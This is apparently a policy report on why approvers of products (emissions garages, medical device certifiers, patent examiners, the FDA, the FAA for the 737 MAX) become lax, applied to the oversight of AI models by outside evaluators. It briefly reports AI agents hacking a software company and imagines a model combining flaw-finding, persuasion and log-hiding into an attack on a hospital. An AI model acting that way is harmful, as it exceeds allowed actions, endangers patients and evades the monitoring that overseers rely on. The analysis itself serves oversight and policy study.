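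The researchers found that competition made garages more lenient, even though a garage could in principle profit from being too strict by charging to repair the cars it failed. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. Each additional competitor, up to the sixth, increased leniency, but by less than the one before. New garages responded most strongly to competition, and garages whose customers were unlikely to leave responded least.

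Areas with more competing test stations might have cleaner cars, so Bennett and colleagues also compared two kinds of test. Cars built before 1996 had their exhaust measured at the tailpipe, and a mechanic could fake a pass by testing a cleaner car instead. From 2004, the state tested newer cars through their onboard computers. Competition increased leniency significantly more for the older cars, whose results were easier to manipulate, and this is difficult to explain by differences in the cars alone.

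The study is observational, and it infers leniency from pass rates rather than from direct evidence of individual mechanics cheating. Other work suggests that cheating is common. Bennett and colleagues cite estimates from California, Mexico and New York that testers fraudulently pass between 20% and 50% of the cars that should fail, though those figures cover all cheating, not just cheating caused by competition. In Salt Lake City, a covert check in 2001 found nearly 10% of facilities openly testing one car in place of another.

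Credit ratings followed a similar pattern. According to Bennett and colleagues, Becker and Milbourn found that ratings rose after a third agency entered the bond-rating market. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia, who compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The gap between the ratings was wider where the agency paid by companies plausibly had more business at stake.

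Adding approvers may therefore both shorten the queue and lower standards. New firms are likely to enter AI evaluation. CNBC (2026) reported that Vals AI, a for-profit evaluator, had grown from eight employees to roughly 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent checks on AI, expects an "influx of capital". If evaluators behave like New York's garages, the newest will be under the most pressure to please their clients. Faveri, Auld and Renckens (2024), in *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom*, predicted a similar problem among the bodies that train and certify AI auditors, which could compete by making their courses cheaper and quicker. If that prediction is right, a certificate might not protect a buyer from a lax auditor.

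### The breast implants and the imaginary hip

Two famous cases involving European medical devices count against client-paid approval, though less conclusively than they first appear to. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. Its notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company. In a 2017 judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union recorded that TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, and never inspected the company's business records or had the implants examined.

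French inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons had reported unusual numbers of ruptures. By then about 300,000 women around the world had PIP implants. In 2013 a French court sentenced the company's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison.

The PIP case shows that a company can deceive its certifier for years, and that certification does not protect patients when nobody compares the product with the paperwork. Purchase records might have exposed the industrial silicone. But the case doesn't show that TÜV Rheinland was lenient with PIP to keep its fee. PIP hid the silicone from the auditors, and the court held that European law had not generally required notified bodies to make unannounced visits or inspect records unless something suggested a problem. A government inspector on a fixed salary who made eight announced visits might also have missed the fraud.

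In an investigation published in October 2012 by the *BMJ*, a medical journal, and the *Daily Telegraph*, a British newspaper, reporters posed as representatives of a Chinese manufacturer and asked notified bodies to approve a hip implant that did not exist. The file they submitted described a metal-on-metal joint resembling one that its maker had recalled in 2010 because too many had failed. A Czech notified body was prepared to accept the design.

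One willing body is enough for an applicant, because a certificate from any notified body allows sale throughout the EU. The test reflects worse on certifiers than the PIP case does, because PIP was determined to deceive its certifier, while the reporters' file openly described the dangerous features. The test cannot show how common willing bodies were, because the reporters did not approach a random sample. The hip was also imaginary, so the test could not get as far as a factory inspection. The reviewers may have been lax, or they may not have recognised the danger. The EU has since tightened its rules for notified bodies.

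### AI evaluators and the companies they assess

An AI evaluator may depend on a developer for access as well as money. METR is a nonprofit that assesses the risk of people losing control of AI systems. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR accepts no compensation for these assessments, but that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to models and free use of them. In a disclosure quoted by NPR, METR acknowledged that such benefits encourage "a cordial relationship with AI companies". It also disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some people on the project in question had close personal relationships with AI company employees.

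An evaluator that refuses a developer's money still depends on the developer for access. In METR's list of assessments from March 2023 to September 2026, the only ones done without company involvement were of the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek and Qwen. To examine a closed model like Heron before release, an evaluator needs the developer's permission, and will need it again for the next model.

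Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, an account of California's new audit laws, quotes state legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan as saying that evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." This is second-hand and does not show that any evaluator softened a report. But a fear of losing access would be very hard to detect from outside, because it would mainly affect what evaluators left out.

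The terms that evaluators accept show developers' bargaining power more clearly. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model before release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and, by its own account in NPR, got four days. According to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". An evaluator that insists on 20 days may not get to do the evaluation at all, because the developer can ask someone else.

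Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture, a consulting firm, is closer to the usual one in Gujarat, because Anthropic chose the evaluator and pays it directly. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that staff from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's. Under a separate business relationship, Accenture also promotes the use of Anthropic's AI tools by other companies. NPR found that the two firms did not address the possible conflict in their press releases.

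An approver may become lax if it has a second business relationship with the applicant. Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron, the energy company whose accounts it audited. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) recounts that Andersen ignored signs of fraud. It also describes less visible ties, such as assessors who own shares in a developer where they used to work or who hope to get a job at one.

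Nobody has shown that Accenture's work for Anthropic is lax. Embedded evaluators with employee-like access can notice things that an outsider with four days cannot, so the arrangement may make evaluators better informed but also more dependent on the company. Anthropic acknowledged, in a statement quoted by CNBC, that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. It said it was paying because the work was urgent and that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

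Dependent evaluators can still publish unwelcome findings. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) hacked Hugging Face, a software company. OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, examine its internal records, and METR helped reveal the scale of what had happened. METR took no payment from OpenAI for that work. It also had other funding, having raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. But OpenAI was under intense public scrutiny at the time, and an evaluator with worrying results about an unknown model would have less leverage.

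### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who can explain a company's records and tell them where to look. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), they alleged that OpenAI had used pretexts to punish them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers.

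Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites ‘significant breach of trust’* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI said it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He said that talking to METR was his job, and he believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

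OpenAI rejected this account. In a 9 October statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. It also said that the breach of trust went beyond what the three had described in their public letter, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The *Wall Street Journal*, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, had reported an allegation that the researchers shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI declined to discuss the matter in detail.

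The public record does not show who is right. A company can legitimately dismiss staff who share secrets without permission, but can also use confidentiality rules to get rid of critics. The three former employees said colleagues had become afraid to speak, and Balesni and Korbak worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to pull back from METR. OpenAI said it remained committed to embedding external assessors and was finalising contracts with them.

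Even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct, employees who do not know what the three did wrong may decide it is safest to tell evaluators as little as possible. Evaluators would then know less without being any more lax. Paying METR from a public fund would not solve this, because the developer would still employ the people METR needed to talk to.

### The case for letting clients pay

The main argument for client payment is that it creates capacity the state lacks. Gujarat's regulator was responsible for about 20,000 plants. New York would have had to build and staff thousands of testing stations to replace its private garages, and drivers would probably have had to travel further. When applicants pay, funding for checks grows with the number of applications, and taxpayers do not have to subsidise a company's product approval.

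Industrial inspection has had successes as well as failures like PIP. Koivula and Tlaie write that after a boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. It became the first of the TÜV organisations, a tradition that includes TÜV Rheinland. The owners funded their own inspections, but the association had a reason to find faults because it also insured the boilers and might have to pay if one exploded. An AI evaluator that only collects a fee lacks this incentive.

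Making the users of an approval pay for it might not work better. In Skreta and Veldkamp's model, ratings that investors initiate are less biased, but the market for information could collapse. One plausible reason is free-riding, since each investor would rather wait for someone else to buy the rating. Hospitals that wanted to know whether Heron was safe might wait for one another in the same way.

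Organisations may also cooperate better with assessors when the assessment is voluntary. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy the law, which makes it harder for assessors to get support for deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan thinks the greater danger is testing for show, and that strong legal requirements can prevent it. Both could be right, since companies may differ in this respect.

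Much of the case for client payment supports charging applicants but does not require letting them choose their evaluators. An authority could collect a fee from every developer, pool the money and assign the evaluators itself. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, favours a pool funded by companies and governments. The new arrangement in Gujarat assigned auditors and paid them from a pool, although the researchers raised the money and the plants did not contribute.

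Taking away applicants' choice of evaluator has a drawback when few people can do the work. Gujarat had dozens of certified audit firms, all of which could measure the same pollutants. According to NPR, there are a few dozen AI evaluation organisations in the world, with very different specialities. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies during their careers. An authority that assigned evaluators at random, or excluded everyone with a connection to the industry, might send Heron to a fully independent team that lacked the expertise to tell whether Heron was dangerous.

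## What do deadlines and workload do to approval decisions?

An official on a fixed salary has no client to lose, but may still approve too much when time is short, because refusing an application usually takes more work than approving it. To refuse, the official has to find a fault, gather evidence and write reasons that can withstand the applicant's reply, while approval may need only a signature. Even a competent and honest official who runs out of time before finding a fault has no grounds to refuse, so the application goes through without the official knowing about the fault.

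### Patent examiners with fewer hours

The US Patent and Trademark Office is a good place to look for this effect. A patent gives an inventor exclusive rights over an invention, which must be new and not obvious. The law presumes that an application qualifies, so an examiner must grant the patent unless they can give a reason to refuse it. A grant needs almost no justification, and a vague refusal saves little time because the examiner must then deal with the applicant's reply. Examiners spend an average of 19 hours on an application, which includes reading it, searching for earlier inventions, writing up objections, responding to the applicant's arguments and often interviewing the applicant's lawyer.

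Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, tested whether examiners grant more patents when they have less time. They used the fact that each promotion on the patent office's pay scale cuts an examiner's hours per application by roughly 10% to 15%. In artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, an examiner at grade 7 gets 45.1 hours per application and one at grade 14 gets 23.4. In compound tools, one of the simplest, the allowance falls from 19.7 hours to 10.2.

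Frakes and Wasserman followed about 9,000 individual examiners through more than a million applications decided between 2002 and 2012. They tracked individuals rather than comparing senior examiners with junior ones because the people who stay long enough to reach grade 14 may have been more lenient from the start. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical group, so a promoted examiner does not start receiving better inventions. Examiners are also promoted after different lengths of service, which helps separate the effect of promotion from that of experience. Some pay rises come without losing any review time, so a higher salary alone is an unlikely explanation. The promotions therefore work as a natural experiment, in which examiners' time changes for reasons unrelated to the merits of the applications.

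Frakes and Wasserman found that the grant rate rose with every promotion. By grade 14, an examiner's grant rate was 18.6 percentage points higher than it had been at grade 7, in an office that granted 68% of applications overall. The increase was 10.3 points after a separate adjustment for years of experience. When examiners stayed at one grade for long enough, their grant rate fell, then jumped again at the next promotion. Perhaps they were learning to find grounds for refusal more quickly, until the next promotion cut the hours they were allowed per application and set them back.

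Promoted examiners cut back most on rejections for obviousness, the slowest kind. These require the examiner to piece together several sources and argue that a skilled person would have combined them, whereas one earlier publication that covers the invention is enough to show that it is not new. Between grades 7 and 14, obviousness fell by 5 percentage points as a share of the grounds for rejection, while other kinds of rejection levelled off in frequency. Examiners also seem to have searched less. Of the earlier inventions listed on each patent, the share found by the examiner rather than disclosed by the applicant fell by 5 percentage points, or by 2 after adjusting for experience. This is a crude measure of searching, and it covers only successful applications.

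Another possible explanation is that examiners at the top grades slack off because they can sign decisions without a supervisor checking their work. But the grant rate also rose after earlier promotions that brought no such freedom, and it is not clear why an examiner who was slacking would neglect obviousness in particular. Frakes and Wasserman concede that supervisors may informally relax their checks at the lower grades too.

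Examiners with more time might also refuse more good inventions, so a higher grant rate does not prove that the extra patents were bad. The researchers looked at 172,103 US patents whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices have similar standards but spend more on each application. Of these patents, 44% succeeded at both foreign offices. Those granted by examiners at grade 14 were 7 percentage points less likely to succeed at both than those granted at grade 7. The extra patents were therefore probably worse than average, although a foreign refusal does not prove that an American patent is invalid.

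Frakes and Wasserman calculate that the office would issue 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year if every examiner had as many hours as one at grade 7. According to IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019), they later estimated that doubling examination time would cut the grant rate by 19 percentage points. The second figure is a larger extrapolation, because doubling the time would give many examiners more than they have ever had.

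The Hamilton Project (2023), an economic policy programme, lists three reforms that the pair propose. The patent office would give examiners more time, particularly senior ones, and limit repeat applications, which add to the backlog. It would also charge more for examining applications and stop charging for issuing patents. The office collects an issuance fee only when it grants a patent, so a shortage of funds gives it a reason to grant patents, even though applicants cannot choose their examiner.

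### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Patent examiners have a limited number of hours for each application, while the FDA has a date by which it should decide. For two decades before 1992, the FDA had no time limit for reviewing new drugs, and critics complained more about its slowness than its refusals. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act then allowed it to collect fees from drug companies and hire more reviewers. In return, it had to meet a deadline in nine out of ten cases, which was 12 months for most new drugs (shortened to 10 in 1997) and six months for priority drugs, which promise a significant improvement on existing treatments. The FDA could lose tens of millions of dollars in fees if it missed this target, but it had less reason to hurry with a drug that was already late.

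The FDA's review deadlines clearly affected when it approved drugs. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) analysed 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. Under the six-month deadline, a priority drug still under review was eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth, and almost 12 times as likely as in the eighth. There was no such peak before the deadlines existed. When the deadline for other drugs fell from 12 months to 10, approval in the tenth month also became much more likely, although the drop afterwards was less clear.

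It is harder to say whether these approvals were worse. In March 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn published a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* linking approvals near the deadline to later safety problems. The FDA said it could not replicate their numbers. Carpenter then admitted some mistakes and published corrected figures. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* summarises them. The safety problems counted were withdrawals and "black box" warnings, the most prominent kind on an American drug label.

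| Drugs approved 1993–2005 | Number in corrected data | Severe safety problem, original figure | Severe safety problem, corrected figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the deadline | 88 | 14% | 15% |
| At other times | 226 | 3% | 5% |

The correction reduced the gap from nearly fivefold to threefold. The corrected percentages represent about 13 drugs near the deadline and 11 at other times, so a few mistakes could noticeably change the result. Carpenter acknowledged that his team had missed four or five black box warnings, but said the FDA's own records omitted "a whole bunch".

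In the 2012 follow-up, Carpenter and colleagues compared 337 drugs and counted an approval as close to the deadline if it came in the last two months before it. They adjusted for the disease, the year of submission, the drug's priority status, the company's record and the number of earlier drugs for the same condition. Drugs approved close to the deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a later black box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. The withdrawal figure is very imprecise, because the published standard error implies a 95% interval from about 1.5 to 32. Safety alerts were also more common for these drugs. Companies stopped selling particular dosage forms of them somewhat more often too, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

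The harm may come from the last stage of the review, when FDA staff settle a drug's label, including its warnings and which patients should not take it. In a 2003 government survey that Carpenter and colleagues cite, staff worried about having too little time for debate, and the inspectors described a "rush to finalize drug labels". So an official could be right to approve a drug but get the conditions wrong. The same could happen with Heron if officials correctly judged it safe for hospital paperwork but ran out of time to write a clear rule against connecting it to medical equipment.

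Carpenter and colleagues also found that, under the deadline system, the FDA was less likely to consult its outside advisory committees about a drug. There is weaker evidence that it consulted them least about drugs approved just before the deadline, since that difference was statistically significant in only one of two models.

In *Time Enough for Safety*, FDA economists Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli also disputed the follow-up, arguing that it left out obvious confounding variables and that its data contained several clear errors. After they cleaned the data and added plausible confounders, the link between time constraints and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. The FDA has an interest in this result, as does a researcher defending his earlier work, but those interests don't show who classified the drugs correctly. With so few withdrawals, a study could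 also miss a real effect. The shift in timing is well established, but the evidence that it harmed patients is suggestive at best.

### Why bunching does not prove a worse review

Any organisation that plans its work to finish on time can be expected to issue many approvals just before a deadline. Douglas Throckmorton, an FDA official, made a similar point against the 2008 study, saying that the FDA approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. In Carpenter's corrected data, however, only 88 of 314 drugs, or 28%, were approved near the deadline. The two sides seem to have disagreed about which drugs to count.

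Even if drugs approved at the deadline really are less safe, the deadline may not be the cause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the FDA approves simple drugs within six months, and 3% of them later turn out to be dangerous. Difficult drugs take until the deadline in month ten, and 10% of them turn out to be dangerous no matter how long anyone studies them. Drugs approved at the deadline would then be dangerous more than three times as often as those approved earlier, but abolishing the deadline would not prevent any of the harm.

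Drugs that miss the deadline are also a flawed comparison group. Some may be late because reviewers found a fault and the company spent months fixing it, which would make them safer than average. To attribute safety problems to the deadline, a researcher needs to show that similar drugs got a worse review because time was running out.

Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, studied dates that have no legal importance. Across the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, 18.6% of drug approvals came in December, compared with about 8.3% if approvals were spread evenly across the year. Approvals also rose at the end of each month and before national holidays. American approvals increased in the week before Thanksgiving and Asian approvals in the week before Lunar New Year, but not the other way round. Officials apparently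 wanted to finish pending work before these dates. A yearly quota is an unlikely explanation in the American case, because the FDA's reporting year ends in September.

Cohen and colleagues found that drugs approved during these rushes had more reported side effects, including deaths, and that the pattern was stronger in Decembers that followed a slow year. They also checked whether the December drugs were harder to assess, and found that they were no more novel in their chemistry or function and had not waited unusually long for a decision. The available application dates showed no sign that companies had timed their submissions to reach officials in December. Side-effect reports are an imperfect measure of safety, since popular drugs attract more of them, but the results held after adjusting for the disease, market size and other differences. This is better evidence of harmful rushing than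 the bunching of approvals alone, although the researchers could not assign drugs to December at random.

The reason a rushed drug reviewer would lean towards approval is less obvious. Carpenter and colleagues note that a refusal before the deadline often just sends work back to the company, so the FDA can refuse with less effort than a patent examiner can. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the pressure to approve comes from how people judge regulators. People can count a year's approvals right away, but side effects may take years to appear, and both industry and patient groups usually campaign for approval.

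Cohen and colleagues roughly estimate that rushed reviews lead to between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. They could not measure how many patients benefited from getting drugs sooner, so they say the overall effect on welfare is unclear. If regulators are normally too cautious, rushing in December could bring them closer to the right standard, but the correction would be arbitrary because it would apply only to drugs under review that month.

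### Thirty days with a frontier model

Outside testers of AI models can have far less time than they need. SecureBio, for example, had four days with Astra, a fifth of the minimum in the evaluators' own standard. Patent examiners who lose half their hours drop the slowest searches, and an evaluator with a fifth of the minimum time probably has to drop more of its work.

If AI evaluators react like patent examiners, they will keep the standard tests, which a computer can run and score overnight, and cut the open-ended search for dangers nobody has listed, which resembles proving obviousness. Heron may be able to find a flaw in a hospital's software, write a convincing email to a nurse and hide its activity from a log. None of these abilities is alarming alone, and a tester needs time to discover that Heron can combine them into an attack. A report based on the standard tests could still look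 complete, particularly if it did not list what the testers had left out.

A window of 30 calendar days, like the one in Washington's voluntary review, contains about 21 working days. A 20-day evaluation would fit only if officials started on the first day and nothing went wrong. They would then have a day or so to discuss the results with the developer, repeat a doubtful test and write up any conditions. FDA staff said they had to rush tasks like these.

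Whether 30 days is enough also depends on how many models arrive at once. Suppose a proper evaluation takes five specialists 20 working days and the agency has ten specialists. It can examine two models a month, or 24 a year, so it has twice the staff it needs for 12 models spread evenly over the year. But if those 12 arrive in three batches of four, each model gets only half the specialist time it needs before the deadline. Major models do arrive close together, as Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did at the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026.

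Frequent updates create a similar problem for a single model. If Heron's developer submits a new version every month and each version needs a fresh evaluation, the team assigned to Heron will never be free. Officials will be tempted to test only what the developer says has changed.

Hiring more people solves only part of this. Ten specialists can run more tests at once than five, but a test that lets an AI agent work on a task for a week still takes a week. If the agent does something suspicious on the sixth day, the testers may need another week to find out whether it would do so again. A short deadline therefore limits some kinds of evidence regardless of budget.

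### Release or refusal when time runs out

The rules need a default outcome for applications that officials don't decide in time. We can compare the two defaults by extending the earlier example, in which a competent approver leaves 200 of 1,000 applications unread.

| Rule for unread applications | Unsafe systems approved | Safe systems approved | Safe systems refused | Unsafe share of approvals |
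|---|---|---|---|---|
| None unread | 20 | 810 | 90 | 2.4% |
| Release by default | 36 | 828 | 72 | 4.2% |
| Refusal by default | 16 | 648 | 252 | 2.4% |

Refusal by default keeps 20 more unsafe systems off the market than release by default, but it also holds back 180 more safe ones. Which default is better depends on how much harm an unsafe system does. Holding back nine safe systems to stop one unsafe one is probably not justified if a typical failure means a badly written letter, but it may be if a failure could mean an attack on a hospital network.

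The default also affects the applications that officials do read. Under release by default, an evaluator who suspects Heron on day 29 but has not proved anything is like a patent examiner who has no written ground for refusal. De Mooy's proposal would put evaluators in this position. Requiring officials to give reasons for a longer hold protects developers from vague suspicion, but the requirement is hardest to meet when the agency is short of staff. A developer could also benefit from using up the 30 days by answering questions slowly or sending a huge file, unless the period began only when the application was complete and paused while officials waited for answers.

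When a missed deadline counts as a refusal, the burden of delay falls on the developer. An overworked official can refuse an application by doing nothing, and a cautious one can avoid blame by letting difficult files expire. The developer has good reason to answer questions quickly, but that won't help if nobody opens the file. A small company may run out of money before it gets another turn, though a large one may be able to wait.

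In the American drug system, a missed FDA deadline neither approves nor rejects a drug. The drug stays off the market while the application remains open, and the agency risks losing fees. This protects patients from drugs approved without review and gives officials a reason to work faster. But the agency is penalized for lateness, which everyone can see immediately, and not for careless review, whose effects may take years to emerge. An AI agency with the same incentive and too few evaluators could meet its deadlines by examining each model less thoroughly.

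Developers could instead have a right to sue over delays. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* explains that people affected by an agency's delay in US rulemaking can sue to compel certain actions that the law requires. A similar right for AI applicants could force an overdue agency to decide without requiring it to approve. But a court order would not give the agency the evaluators it lacks, and the agency might comply by taking staff off another model's review.

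## How do authorities come to approve things they do not understand?

If nobody has told an official about a danger, extra time may not reveal it. Honest officials with enough hours can still approve things they do not understand, and this can happen in at least four ways:

- The applicant leaves out the fact that matters, or spreads it over so many documents that nobody puts it together.
- The approver lets the applicant's own employees do the checking.
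- The applicant changes the product after the review and does not report the change.
- The approver relies on an earlier approval that never covered the dangerous part.

All four failures contributed to the FAA's approval of the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the airliners crashed within five months, killing 346 people. Investigators have documented the case unusually well, but because the failures overlapped, nobody can say how much each one contributed.

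### How the software grew

The Boeing 737 MAX is an updated version of an aircraft that the FAA first approved in 1967. Its engines are larger than its predecessor's and positioned differently, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the nose pointed too high, MCAS pushed it down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing on the tail.

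After the crashes, the FAA asked the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from its own staff, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, to examine how it had approved the flight controls. The panel's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), describes how MCAS changed. Boeing first designed it for tight turns at high speed, where the aircraft might otherwise have failed the FAA's handling requirements. During flight tests, Boeing found that the aircraft also handled unacceptably at low speed as it approached a stall, the point at which the wings lose lift, so it extended MCAS to cover that situation.

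At low speed, the stabiliser has to move further to have the same effect. The *Seattle Times* reported in March 2019 that the limit on how far MCAS could move it in one activation had risen from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. MCAS could also activate repeatedly, and it relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor was faulty, MCAS could push the nose down when there was no need.

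Following FAA guidance, Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise and respond to a false MCAS activation within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second, so the stabiliser would have moved just over one degree by then, which Boeing thought a pilot could overcome. If a pilot took ten seconds, it would have moved the full 2.5 degrees. The three-second reaction time in the guidance dated back to at least 1968, and the panel found no studies to support it. A NASA study had found that working airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event.

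### What Boeing told the FAA

Boeing applied for approval of the first 737 MAX in June 2012. By May 2013, its engineers were discussing what to call the MCAS software. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), an investigation by the committee's Democratic staff, quotes a complaint in Boeing's compliance database that "every new buzzword" cost Boeing and the airlines money because they had to change manuals and training. According to notes from June 2013, emphasising MCAS as a new function might have a "greater certification and training impact". The team decided to use the name only inside the company and describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system that also moved the stabiliser.

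Boeing planned for pilots who already flew the previous 737 to need only a short course, such as a lecture or a computer tutorial, to fly the MAX. A new flight control function that required simulator training would have made that impossible.

In a 2020 timeline that the committee quotes, the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General found that Boeing's early briefings presented MCAS as a change to Speed Trim that would activate only in limited conditions. FAA engineers therefore did not examine it in detail. Calling MCAS an extension of Speed Trim was technically accurate, as the committee concedes, and Boeing did give the FAA information about MCAS, some of which described it as new.

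The information about MCAS that did reach the FAA was split between several documents, because many of Boeing's submissions were revised versions of those for the previous 737. Different groups of officials therefore heard about different parts of the system. An official who learnt that MCAS relied on one sensor might not have worried if they believed it could barely move the stabiliser, while one who knew how far it could move the stabiliser might have assumed that it used both sensors.

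The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that the FAA was "not completely unaware" of MCAS but could not easily recognise its implications. The panel believes that if the technical staff had known the details, the FAA would probably have opened a formal inquiry into this new use of the stabiliser. That inquiry would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the control that pilots use to raise the nose. The panel made this judgement after two crashes, when it already knew where to look, so it may overestimate what the FAA would have found.

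The FAA received Boeing's analysis of what could go wrong too late to influence the design. It also received only a summary, while important assumptions remained in Boeing's internal documents. In one of these documents, dated 30 March 2016, Boeing recorded that one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation in a simulator and had found the result "catastrophic". According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing did not share this with the FAA, and the rules did not require it to.

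An assumption can also go unnoticed when it is built into a single number. One kind of MCAS failure counted as "hazardous", so its probability could be no higher than one in 10 million. To meet that limit, Boeing multiplied the probability that the system would fail by a one-in-1,000 chance that the aircraft would be flying in a particular range of conditions. A failure probability of one in 10,000 was then enough to pass. The panel thought the one-in-1,000 figure was meant for choosing flight tests and did not belong in this calculation. An official who saw only the final probability would have had no reason to question the one-in-1,000 figure.

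Boeing also failed to properly report that it had extended MCAS to low speeds. The panel found that Boeing did not update the certification plans or some of the safety documents to reflect the change. In March 2016 the FAA agreed to let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA group that decided how much training pilots needed was not fully aware of what MCAS did, so it could not judge whether pilots needed to know about it.

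The committee's staff could not tell whether Boeing had meant to deceive anyone or had shown poor judgement. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA's training group about MCAS, but a jury acquitted one of them, Mark Forkner, of fraud the next year. Approvers of AI products have had similar disputes about what an applicant disclosed, notably over Cruise's robotaxi permits. Passengers face the same danger whether an applicant hid a fact or buried it by accident, but the difference matters for prevention, because penalties for lying do little to stop approvers from missing a fact that is spread across several honest documents.

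### Boeing employees who checked for the FAA

Under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization, the FAA lets certain Boeing employees decide whether Boeing's designs meet the rules. Boeing pays them, but they are supposed to represent the FAA. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that oversaw it had 45, of whom 24 were engineers.

Those 24 engineers had to check whatever the FAA had not delegated and also audit Boeing's unit. They covered five families of aircraft, with two technical staff assigned to each, and some were new and had little experience of this work. At the start of the MAX project, the FAA let Boeing's unit approve about 40% of the certification plans. Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* reports that the FAA had delegated 87% of the certification work by 2016, including the plans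 that covered MCAS. The FAA at first kept the safety documents on MCAS for itself but later delegated those too.

In 2013, the Boeing team working on MCAS asked one of the employees who represented the FAA whether they could present it as part of Speed Trim, and he agreed. In 2016, more than two years before the first crash, an employee in the same role raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated activations and about what a faulty sensor could make MCAS do. Both problems later contributed to the crashes. Boeing did not make adequate changes to the design in response to his concerns, and the FAA never heard about them because he did not pass them on.

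Boeing's procedures made it harder for such concerns to reach the FAA. An employee with a question had to try to settle it inside Boeing's unit first. Boeing let employees contact FAA engineers directly only to clarify technical points about an approved method, and they then had to give the unit a summary of the conversation. The Joint Authorities Technical Review also found signs of undue pressure on these employees. According to HSToday's summary of a 2021 review by the inspector general, the unit's structure did not make its staff independent enough.

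This failure differs from the one in Gujarat, where auditors could measure pollution accurately but reported false readings. Boeing's representatives may have checked a great deal honestly and well, but the FAA had few ways to learn what they knew except from them, so it could not tell whether they had missed something or kept quiet.

Delegation has a strong defence, though. Most aviation authorities use it because manufacturers employ experts that governments lack. When the panel wrote, the American system had seen only one airline passenger death in more than ten years. The panel did not object to the amount of delegation, provided that the authority stays involved. It believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design. But an inexperienced FAA engineer with the same scattered documents might have approved MCAS too.

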